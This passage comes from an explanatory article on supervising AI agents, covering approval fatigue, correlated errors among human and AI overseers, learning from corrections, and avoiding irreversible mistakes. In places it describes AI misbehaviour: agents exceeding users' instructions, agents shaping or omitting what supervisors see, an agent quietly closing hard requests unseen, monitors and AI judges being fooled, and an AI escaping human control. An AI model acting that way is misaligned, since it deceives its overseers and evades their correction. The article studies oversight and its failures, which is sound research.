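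| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight. Excluding the call, the totals are 32% and 61%. The group with rules approved more even though it saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average instead of 18, so the number of prompts can't explain the difference. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups were not fully random.

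Approving finished work is harder still, because the fault may not be visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which approvals need rechecking. Time spent was more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

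Knowledge of the subject helped, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that professional developers use a similar shortcut, treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

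These failures resemble automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Clicking "approve" usually takes the least effort. But the bias may be weaker among people doing their real jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and more in studies with paid online workers.

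Looking for more evidence doesn't always correct the bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed participants answers from a language model and had them know that the model was usually right. After researching the question online, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. An agent that proposes one action and asks for approval may therefore get a less independent judgement than one that presents two options without a recommendation.

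### Supplying a missing fact

A supervisor who supplies a fact doesn't have to find the flaw in a proposal, but may still leave out what the agent needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 tasks such as planning delivery routes and staff rosters. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. A person in the role of operator knows the missing facts, for example that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

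The researchers recorded 79 sessions in which 19 participants played the operator, covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies when a language model played the operator. Participants often wrote only that the plan was wrong. Lack of information can't explain these omissions, because participants had notes listing the hidden facts, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and optional hints about which note a question concerned.

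The omissions did little harm to the final result in this study. With human operators, 7.6% of final plans were infeasible, compared with 6.1% with the simulated operator. The agent could infer even from a bare rejection that something was wrong, and it had two more attempts to find out what. Without those attempts, the results would have been much worse, because about a third of the initial plans were infeasible with human operators and almost half with the simulated one. The simulated operator was therefore more helpful after a mistake.

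An ideal simulated supervisor isolates an agent's skill at asking questions, but the score doesn't predict how well the agent will do with a person. Suppose a task description leaves out four necessary facts and the agent asks exactly the right four questions. In HiL-Bench, it gets all four facts. With a supervisor who answers 90% of questions completely and correctly, it gets all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), unless it notices the poor answers and asks again. A benchmark whose answers are always complete can't test whether an agent does this.

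Tang and colleagues also built a simulated operator modelled on their human sessions, and it withheld the correcting fact about as often as people did. In a single run of 24 tasks, the agent's final plans were optimal in 20 with this operator and 17 with the more forthcoming one, and infeasible in 4 and 3 respectively. Differences this small could be chance, but they give no reason to assume that more realistic answers always lower an agent's score.

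### Taking over

When the agent hands over control, the supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation and enough skill to continue, but no longer has to explain anything to the agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that working with agents erodes both the understanding and the skill. Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new measurements. One well-known finding is that people who only monitor an automated system lose track of its state and perform worse when they have to step in, which is called the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In 1983 Bainbridge described a related effect as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice when a system can do more by itself, so they are less prepared when it fails.

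The supervisor in CoinRun was another program, so it could continue from any position without a pause and never got out of practice. A person who takes over from a coding agent after 45 minutes of independent work may have to read dozens of changed files before doing anything useful. Any estimate of the time a query takes should include this reading. If the situation cannot wait, the person has to act without fully understanding it.

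Asking less often reduces approval fatigue, but it also gives supervisors less practice and less reason to stay alert. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. When a task without defects came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that heightened attention can fade after a single uneventful task.

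Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognize fatigue, and giving them regular work that maintains their skills. Human involvement can still be worthwhile without these measures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which collaboration between agents and people improved performance, although it took more steps when a simulated user stood in for the person.

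### What the supervisor can see

Supervisors base their answers on the question and any images, files or logs that come with it. If two situations look identical based on this information, even a careful expert can't tell them apart. If the two situations need different answers, the supervisor will sometimes give the wrong answer in at least one of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that permission prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users see this prompt 1,000 times and the script is harmful 10 times. A user who always approves is right 99% of the time but stops none of the harm. Refusing every time would be better only if a harmful script did more than 99 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Reading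 the prompt more closely wouldn't help users tell which scripts are harmful, but a list of the files each script would delete might.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A supervisor can't tell any of this from the command alone.

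The problem is worse when the agent decides what the supervisor sees, because an agent with a wrong goal may leave out what it has failed to learn about. The CoinRun agent's features seem not to represent the coin. If that agent could write its own questions, it might describe a ledge and ask how far to jump, and a supervisor with only this description could answer correctly without learning that there was a coin. A person who approves the coffee robot's next movement needs a camera view that includes the vase. An agent can leave out important information without intending to mislead, though some agents may also have an incentive to shape what the supervisor sees.

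Supervisors can also have false beliefs, like the testers who mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation. If a model had merely asked for permission to attack a particular server, the testers might well have agreed.

Whether more information helps a supervisor depends on the kind of information. In tests using attacks written by the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic cut the share of attacks its classifier missed from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. But when Anthropic had earlier added the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, the classifier got worse at catching actions the user had not authorized. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and left more room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. The two results come from different tests, but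 both support giving supervisors reliable facts rather than the agent's account of what it is doing.

### Independent and shared errors

Asking several supervisors seems an obvious way to reduce mistakes. If three supervisors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If three supervisors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the extra two supervisors add nothing. Their agreement would also be misleading, because they would all be wrong together in 100 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 1 in 1,000 for independent supervisors.

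People who see the same inadequate prompt have a reason to make the same mistake. Majority voting can also increase errors if most supervisors are wrong. If each reviewer has a 13.6% chance of blocking a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's study, a majority of three independent reviewers would block it only 5% of the time. Letting any one of the three block it would raise this to about 35%, but would also cause more needless refusals.

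For two AI overseers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two overseers accept false claims 10% and 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. That rises to 5%, the maximum possible with these error rates, if the less reliable overseer makes every mistake the other one makes.

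Choosing models from different developers can reduce shared errors, but choosing more accurate overseers can matter more. Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of mixing developers with 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations to determine whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the same change in correlation would reduce shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%.

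Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

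k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6.

Progress in AI may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight as models' errors become more alike.

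A human and an AI system should have different weaknesses, but this is not guaranteed. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of them. The testers would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present each overseer with a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses overseers whose wrong answers don't contradict each other, and a supervisor with a firm but mistaken idea of the goal would probably give such answers.

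### AI systems as supervisors

AI supervisors are cheap, fast and available in large numbers, and they don't tire. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. AI supervisors may also be able to judge work that they could not do themselves. In an early example of AI supervision, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) used GPT-4 to supervise an agent trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. In training the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the agent tended to learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

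GPT-4 judged correctly in 77% of 100 cases whether a given path reached the cheese, but it could solve only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. The gap is smaller than it looks because half of the paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, whereas a random path would rarely solve a maze. Still, the judgements were good enough to be useful. Nait El Barj and Sautory let the agent act in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of its attempts, and rewarded the agent according to those preferences during the rest of its training. In most training setups, the agent then found misplaced cheese more often than one trained only on the original reward. It did no better in the setup where the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable in training.

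GPT-4 could check for the right goal because the researchers had told it that the mouse should get the cheese. An agent with a wrong goal lacks this information, and a supervising model can supply it only if the model has it too. A supervising model that has learned the same proxy goal as the agent would approve the wrong behaviour. For example, the language models that learned to choose option A would be poor judges of one another. Kim and colleagues observed this effect with ordinary errors when they had one model grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers.

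The mistakes of Anthropic's classifier show how hard it is to judge what a user wants. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anyone who knows computer systems can recognize a destructive command, but only the user can say whether they want it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

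AI supervisors, like people, are also open to suggestion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could use tools to verify another agent's work. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had already collected decisive evidence. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

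To combine the strengths of both, an AI system can screen every action and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Yan tried this with a third group of 44 participants. A language model reviewed all 18 actions in advance, let 8 through and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the request. The participants still approved these unrequested actions 46% of the time, slightly more often than the group that had to decide on every action.

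## Whether an answer corrects the policy or only the action

Overriding an agent's action doesn't change the policy that chose it. In the CoinRun studies, the agent learned nothing from the help it received, so it needed the same help in the next level with a misplaced coin. The agents in *YRC-Bench* (2025) also finish their training before the supervisor helps them. Trinh and colleagues list learning from the supervisor's actions as future work and suggest it could eventually reduce how often an agent needs to ask.

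Retraining on the supervisor's answers could greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents ask 100 questions on their first day in a new setting. If they learn nothing, they will ask 3,000 in 30 days. If retraining every night halves the daily number, they will ask fewer than 200 over the same period. The company can also copy the retrained policy to every agent, so an answer given to one may keep the others from asking the same question.

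Learning from answers also makes wrong answers more harmful, because a mistaken answer in the training data can affect every later decision of the same kind, while a mistaken override affects only one action. In an essay on giving advanced AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that rewarding a system for lies or cheating that its evaluators miss may make it more likely to behave dangerously in new situations. He adds that nobody yet knows which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour.

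### Learning from the states the agent reaches

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a standard way to turn a supervisor's answers into a better policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It addresses a weakness of plain imitation, where the learner trains to copy what an expert did in each state while performing a task. A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the data contain few examples of how to get out of it.

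DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert gives the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The designers add these labelled states to all the earlier data.
4. The learner retrains on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation. In the simplest version, the learner stays in control throughout step 2, so the expert's label has no effect on what happens next. This is the reverse of the CoinRun studies, where the supervisor's answer changed the action but not the policy.

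Ross and colleagues compare the worst cases for a plain imitator and for DAgger. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and a plain imitator errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One error may take the imitator into states it has never seen, where it may err at every remaining step. The first error can happen at any of the T steps and add up to T to the total penalty, so the expected extra penalty can be as high as about εT². For DAgger, the bound is about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant.

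With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound for plain imitation is 0.01 × 100² = 100. This guarantees nothing, because the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. For DAgger, the bound is 1 with u = 1 and 10 with u = 10. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's ε is the error rate on the states that its successive policies reached. These are more varied than the expert's states, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve on them. The bound also leaves out a constant term.

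Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track, with a human expert providing the steering labels. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, because most of the expert's laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, plain imitators often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to escape.

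### What the method assumes

The expert has to label every state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never have entered. This was manageable in the kart experiment, where a lap produced about 1,000 data points at five per second, so 20 laps took a little over an hour. The Mario experiment used 5,000 data points per round for 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total, and its expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Few human supervisors could provide that many labels or have that much information.

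The learner must also be able to represent a policy that agrees with the expert across all the data. The CoinRun agent's features seem to leave out the coin. If designers retrained only the last layer of its network, which turns the features into actions, even perfect labels might not teach it to turn back for a coin. Retraining would have to change the earlier layers too.

Finally, the learner must be allowed to fail while it collects data. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, but a robot that learns this way in a real kitchen has to break the vase before the expert can label the states that follow.

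An agent that asks only when it is uncertain gets labels only for the states in which it asks. If it is confident in a wrong goal, the states that would expose the error never enter the training data, and retraining leaves its behaviour in those states unchanged. Designers can counter this by requesting some labels at random. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of triggering a question, and the agent spends ten steps near a misplaced coin in each of 1,000 levels. The supervisor will then label about 100 of those steps, however confident the agent was.

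### Answers that separate the goals

DAgger's guarantee applies to situations like those the expert labeled. If the coin was on the right in all of them, the labels fit "go right" and "get the coin" equally well, and the retrained agent may still pursue either. An answer helps distinguish two goals only if the goals call for different answers.

Suppose an ideal learner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, gives the goal "get the coin" a probability of 1% and "go right" 99%. Suppose also that the supervisor's answers are correct 95% of the time. In a level where the coin is on the right, the supervisor answers "right" with probability 0.95 under either goal, so no number of these answers changes the learner's beliefs. When the agent has already passed the coin, the supervisor answers "left" with probability 0.95 if the goal is the coin, but only 0.05 if the goal is to go right. Each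 "left" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by 19. The probability rises from 1% to 16% after one such answer, 78% after two and 99% after three.

With a less reliable supervisor, the agent needs more answers. If only 60% are correct, each "left" multiplies the odds by 1.5, and it takes 12 of them to raise the probability above 50%. This assumes the supervisor's errors are independent. If the supervisor has the wrong goal in mind, more answers make the agent more confident in that goal.

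The best time to ask may therefore depend on whether the aim is to prevent a mistake or to correct the policy. The CoinRun agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. This was too late to prevent the mistake, but the answer "go left" is inconsistent with a goal of going right. Asking earlier in the level, before a gap that the agent has to jump whether its goal is to reach the coin or to go right, might keep it from falling but wouldn't show which goal is correct.

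However, separating two goals doesn't rule out every other proxy. "Run to the wall, then turn back" also fits all the answers given at the wall, and an agent with this goal would still run past a coin on a high ledge in both directions. To rule it out, the supervisor has to answer questions in levels where turning back isn't enough to reach the coin. An explanation such as "the coin is behind you" could exclude many proxies at once if the agent can connect the word "coin" to the object on the screen.

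### How many distinguishing examples training needs

The ideal learner needed only a handful of answers because it compared just two goals and weighed every answer correctly. Neural networks can need far more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose minimax-regret method searches for levels where the agent does badly, also tested ordinary training. They trained agents in three maze tasks, with the goals diverging in 0.001% to 10% of training levels, and then measured how well the agents did on levels where the goals diverge.

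| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in levels where the goals coincide, but in the other levels they competently pursued the proxy. More training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

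The necessary share of distinguishing levels also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input marked each only once, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Designers therefore can't apply a figure such as 10% from one task to another.

These results suggest a difficulty for DAgger, which adds new answers to the old data. Suppose an agent's data cover 100,000 levels where the goals coincide, and its supervisor then corrects it in 1,000 levels where they diverge. The corrections make up about 1% of the data. That share was enough in Cheese on a Dish, but not in Cheese in the Corner. If the designers use each corrected level 11 times, the corrections' share rises to about 10%.

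The regret-based methods do something similar automatically. One of them stores the levels in which the agent seems to score furthest below the best possible, and trains on them repeatedly. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal with a share of only 1%. When the researchers gave the most flexible method the true best score for each level, it succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested.

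A method that doesn't know the best possible score in a level has to estimate it, for instance from the highest score the agent has achieved there. If the agent has never done well in that level, the estimate is too low and the level looks unimportant. In Keys and Chests, this made the most flexible method do worse than ordinary training. A supervisor who shows the agent how to do well in such a level would supply the missing score.

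### Correcting an agent that already has a goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed in the distinguishing levels from the start of training. A supervisor's corrections usually come later, when the policy has already learned a goal. Brown and Young trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and tested how a second stage of training affected the goal learned in the first. They trained 12 agents on a single object each, then trained copies in a second stage with a red or black goal object, which produced 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first.

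The second stage of training added a goal without erasing the first. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Two-stage agents generally showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training raises the values of the goal's two features until their sum reaches a fixed level.

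Suppose this level is 1.4, all values start at zero, and the agent learns colours and shapes equally fast. After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.7. The red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 0.7, half to red and half to cross. The final values are 1.05 for red, 0.70 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. The red cross is therefore worth 1.40 and the red diamond 1.75, so an agent whose latest training rewarded only the red cross would still prefer the red diamond if it saw both.

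The second stage fails in this example because the mazes contain only the red cross, so the agent never loses reward by going for a diamond. In the model, training with the wrong object also in view lowers the value of that object's features. Corrections should therefore come from situations where the proxy and the intended goal are both available and lead to different places.

The score during retraining can hide a wrong goal, because an agent that does well right after a correction may not have needed to change what it pursues. Many agents did worse for a while when they were retrained on a new goal, but some did not, because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

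The order of the stages had a limited effect. Reversing it often changed an agent's preferences noticeably when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not. Where agents had a clear preference, Brown and Young's full model predicted it correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order and 77.3% for one that considered only the last stage. This suggests that the lateness of a correction is a smaller problem than the continuing influence of earlier training.

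The study's second training stage was also as long as the first, whereas a supervisor's answers will usually be a tiny fraction of the original training. The researchers used small mazes and one type of network, and trained each agent only once, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. They cite the many training stages of modern AI models as a reason to study the question, but did not test such models.

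### When continued correction can be enough

All of these methods let the agent make mistakes while it learns. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described this as acceptable when a situation is "low-stakes", meaning that no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but it then learns from the decisions it faces, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm in total.

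The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, T the number of decisions, and k the delay in learning, so that a decision can draw on all data up to k decisions earlier. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that has the right goal, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision is then ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, it is 0.01. With k = 1,000 it is 1, which is no guarantee. Slow retraining can therefore undermine the argument even when each decision matters little. The proof covers only a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, though there are reasons to expect neural networks to behave similarly.

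An agent that sorts customers' requests is a good test of the condition. Suppose it handles 2,000 requests a day and staff need one minute to redirect each mistake. A new product appears, and the agent misdirects 600 requests on the first day. If retraining every night halves the daily errors, the agent will misdirect fewer than 1,200 of the year's 730,000 requests because of the new product, and redirecting them will take staff at most 20 hours. The corrections are also informative, because staff redirect a request only when they disagree with the agent's choice. Correcting the agent and retraining it are probably enough in this case.

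This works only if the staff's corrections reflect what the company wants. Suppose the agent can also close requests, and it learns to close difficult ones with a polite reply. If customers give up and staff never look at closed requests, no correction reaches the training data. Each case is trivial, but the harm could build up for years. Low stakes therefore remove the need to anticipate every new situation, but supervision must still be accurate. The condition also fails if a system can quickly interfere with its own retraining or take control away from people.

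A small change in the environment raised the stakes for the tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues studied. As long as the trees could grow back, the agent could learn from felling too many. In the variant where they could not regrow once all were gone, each cut looked much like the one before, but ρ was enormous for the last tree, and retraining afterwards could not bring back the forest.

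### When the first failure is too costly

Carlsmith considers irreversible errors on a much larger scale, where an AI system has a real opportunity to escape human control and people rely on it not to take it. Nobody can test directly whether the system would refuse without creating that danger, so designers have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may have no chance to correct the system and try again. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

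Even after the first success, each move to a new kind of dangerous situation has to work the first time, although earlier successes provide some evidence and the systems involved can help with later attempts. More capable systems also have dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer situations where testing is safe.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. A system also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. But in both of his examples, long experience of human behaviour or well-tested physics gave people good reasons to expect success. Carlsmith argues that AI developers need a comparable science of how systems generalize, based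 on extensive experiments and on tools for examining what happens inside them.

Ordinary correction might not produce such reliability even on safe inputs. Carlsmith describes a possible "whack-a-mole" pattern, in which testers find bad behaviour and train it away, but the retraining causes new problems elsewhere. Thorough testing should at least reveal this pattern. If it occurs, the number of past corrections is little help in predicting how the system will behave in the next unfamiliar situation.

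A less extreme case shows where his argument applies. Suppose an agent manages a company's data and can delete both the live files and the backups, which would ruin the company. The designers can build copies of the system and give the agent 10,000 tempting but disastrous requests. If it refuses them all, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of this kind is below about 0.03%. At 0.03%, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 real requests of this kind would still be about 26%. The estimate also doesn't cover kinds of request that the designers didn't think of.

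In this example the designers can make a realistic copy, where the agent can learn from harmless failures. They can also require a person's permission for every deletion of a backup. The permission rule brings a high-stakes problem closer to a low-stakes one, because the agent can learn from its minor mistakes while a supervisor decides on the actions that could do serious harm. Carlsmith's argument is strongest where neither measure works, because no copy is realistic enough and nobody can list the dangerous actions in advance.

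The coffee robot falls between these cases. It can learn from spilled coffee by the low-stakes method, since each spill takes only a few minutes to clean up and provides a useful label. For the vase, it has to ask before it moves its arm, without ever having learned from a broken one.

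## How many questions safety requires when errors are irreversible

If the coffee robot asked before every movement to make sure it didn't break the vase, it wouldn't save anyone any work. Several mathematical results show when an agent can avoid irreversible errors while asking less and less often, and roughly how many questions it needs to ask.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent starts in a state with two possible actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where it earns 0. Nothing in the starting state shows which action is which. An agent that learns only by trying gets a single attempt, and in a run of T steps it loses T − 1 in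 reward if it chooses wrong. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because one that chooses Heaven would choose Hell in an equally possible world where the two actions are swapped.

Most learning algorithms do badly on such problems because they explore. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a trap in which an agent earns 1 on each step that it takes action a, but earns nothing from then on if it ever takes action b. Suppose an agent chooses at random between the two on 1% of its steps and otherwise takes a. It has a 0.5% chance of taking b on each step, and so a 99.3% chance of falling into the trap within 1,000 steps. Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

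These algorithms often come with proofs that they learn well, but the proofs don't account for irreversible errors. Some assume that the agent can recover from any state, or that someone resets it regularly. Others measure regret only from the state the agent has already reached, so an agent in Hell has zero regret because no other action available there would earn more.

If the supervisor knows the way to Heaven, the agent needs to ask only once. But a real agent faces a long series of such choices and almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge which of the supervisor's earlier answers still apply.

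### A model of repeated danger

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study such a series of choices. On each of T steps, the agent observes a situation x, described by n numbers. It either chooses an action itself or queries the supervisor, who shows what they would do, and the agent does the same. The payoff µ of an action is the probability of getting through that step without an irreversible error, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs,

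µ₁ × µ₂ × … × µ_T.

Regret in this model is the supervisor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual aim in learning theory, where only the average loss per step has to shrink. An algorithm that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps meets the usual standard, even though any one of those errors could end the run.

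The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely after a risky manoeuvre doesn't learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. So all the agent's information comes from queries. But because the payoffs don't influence what the agent does, a guarantee holds for every set of payoffs that fits the model's assumptions, and designers don't have to list the possible irreversible errors in advance.

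### Local generalization

To reuse an old answer, the agent needs some reason to expect that it still applies. The model assumes what Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. If π(x) is the action the supervisor would choose in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|µ(x, π(x)) − µ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a fixed number. In words, suppose the agent is in x and copies the answer the supervisor would give in x′. Its chance of avoiding an irreversible error then differs from what the right answer would give by at most L times the distance. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.01, copying the answer adds at most 0.02 to the risk.

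The n numbers can encode anything about the situation, so the distance doesn't have to be physical. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so they should be close together. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, an encoding of size alone would break the assumption, and a suitable one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to be able to compute how far its present situation is from the nearest relevant one in which it has asked. It doesn't need to know L or the encoding.

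An invented example shows why the agent needs an assumption like local generalization. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, and the supervisor gives the same answer in all but one of them, where the usual action is certain to be fatal. An agent that asks at random on 0.1% of its steps will meet the exceptional kind about 100 times in a million steps. The first time, it has a 99.9% chance of acting without asking, so it almost certainly fails even though the supervisor's policy is very simple. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a general version that also covers cleverer ways of choosing when to ask. Without local generalization, an agent that asks on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero can't reliably avoid irreversible errors, even when the supervisor's policy comes from a simple class and the situations are random.

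### Why asking rarely can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough. The paper's impossibility theorem shows that if an algorithm queries the supervisor on a vanishing share of its steps, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. So for any such algorithm, there are environments where the supervisor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to make an irreversible error.

The proof uses environments in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other's payoff is 1 at both borders and dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the borders, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

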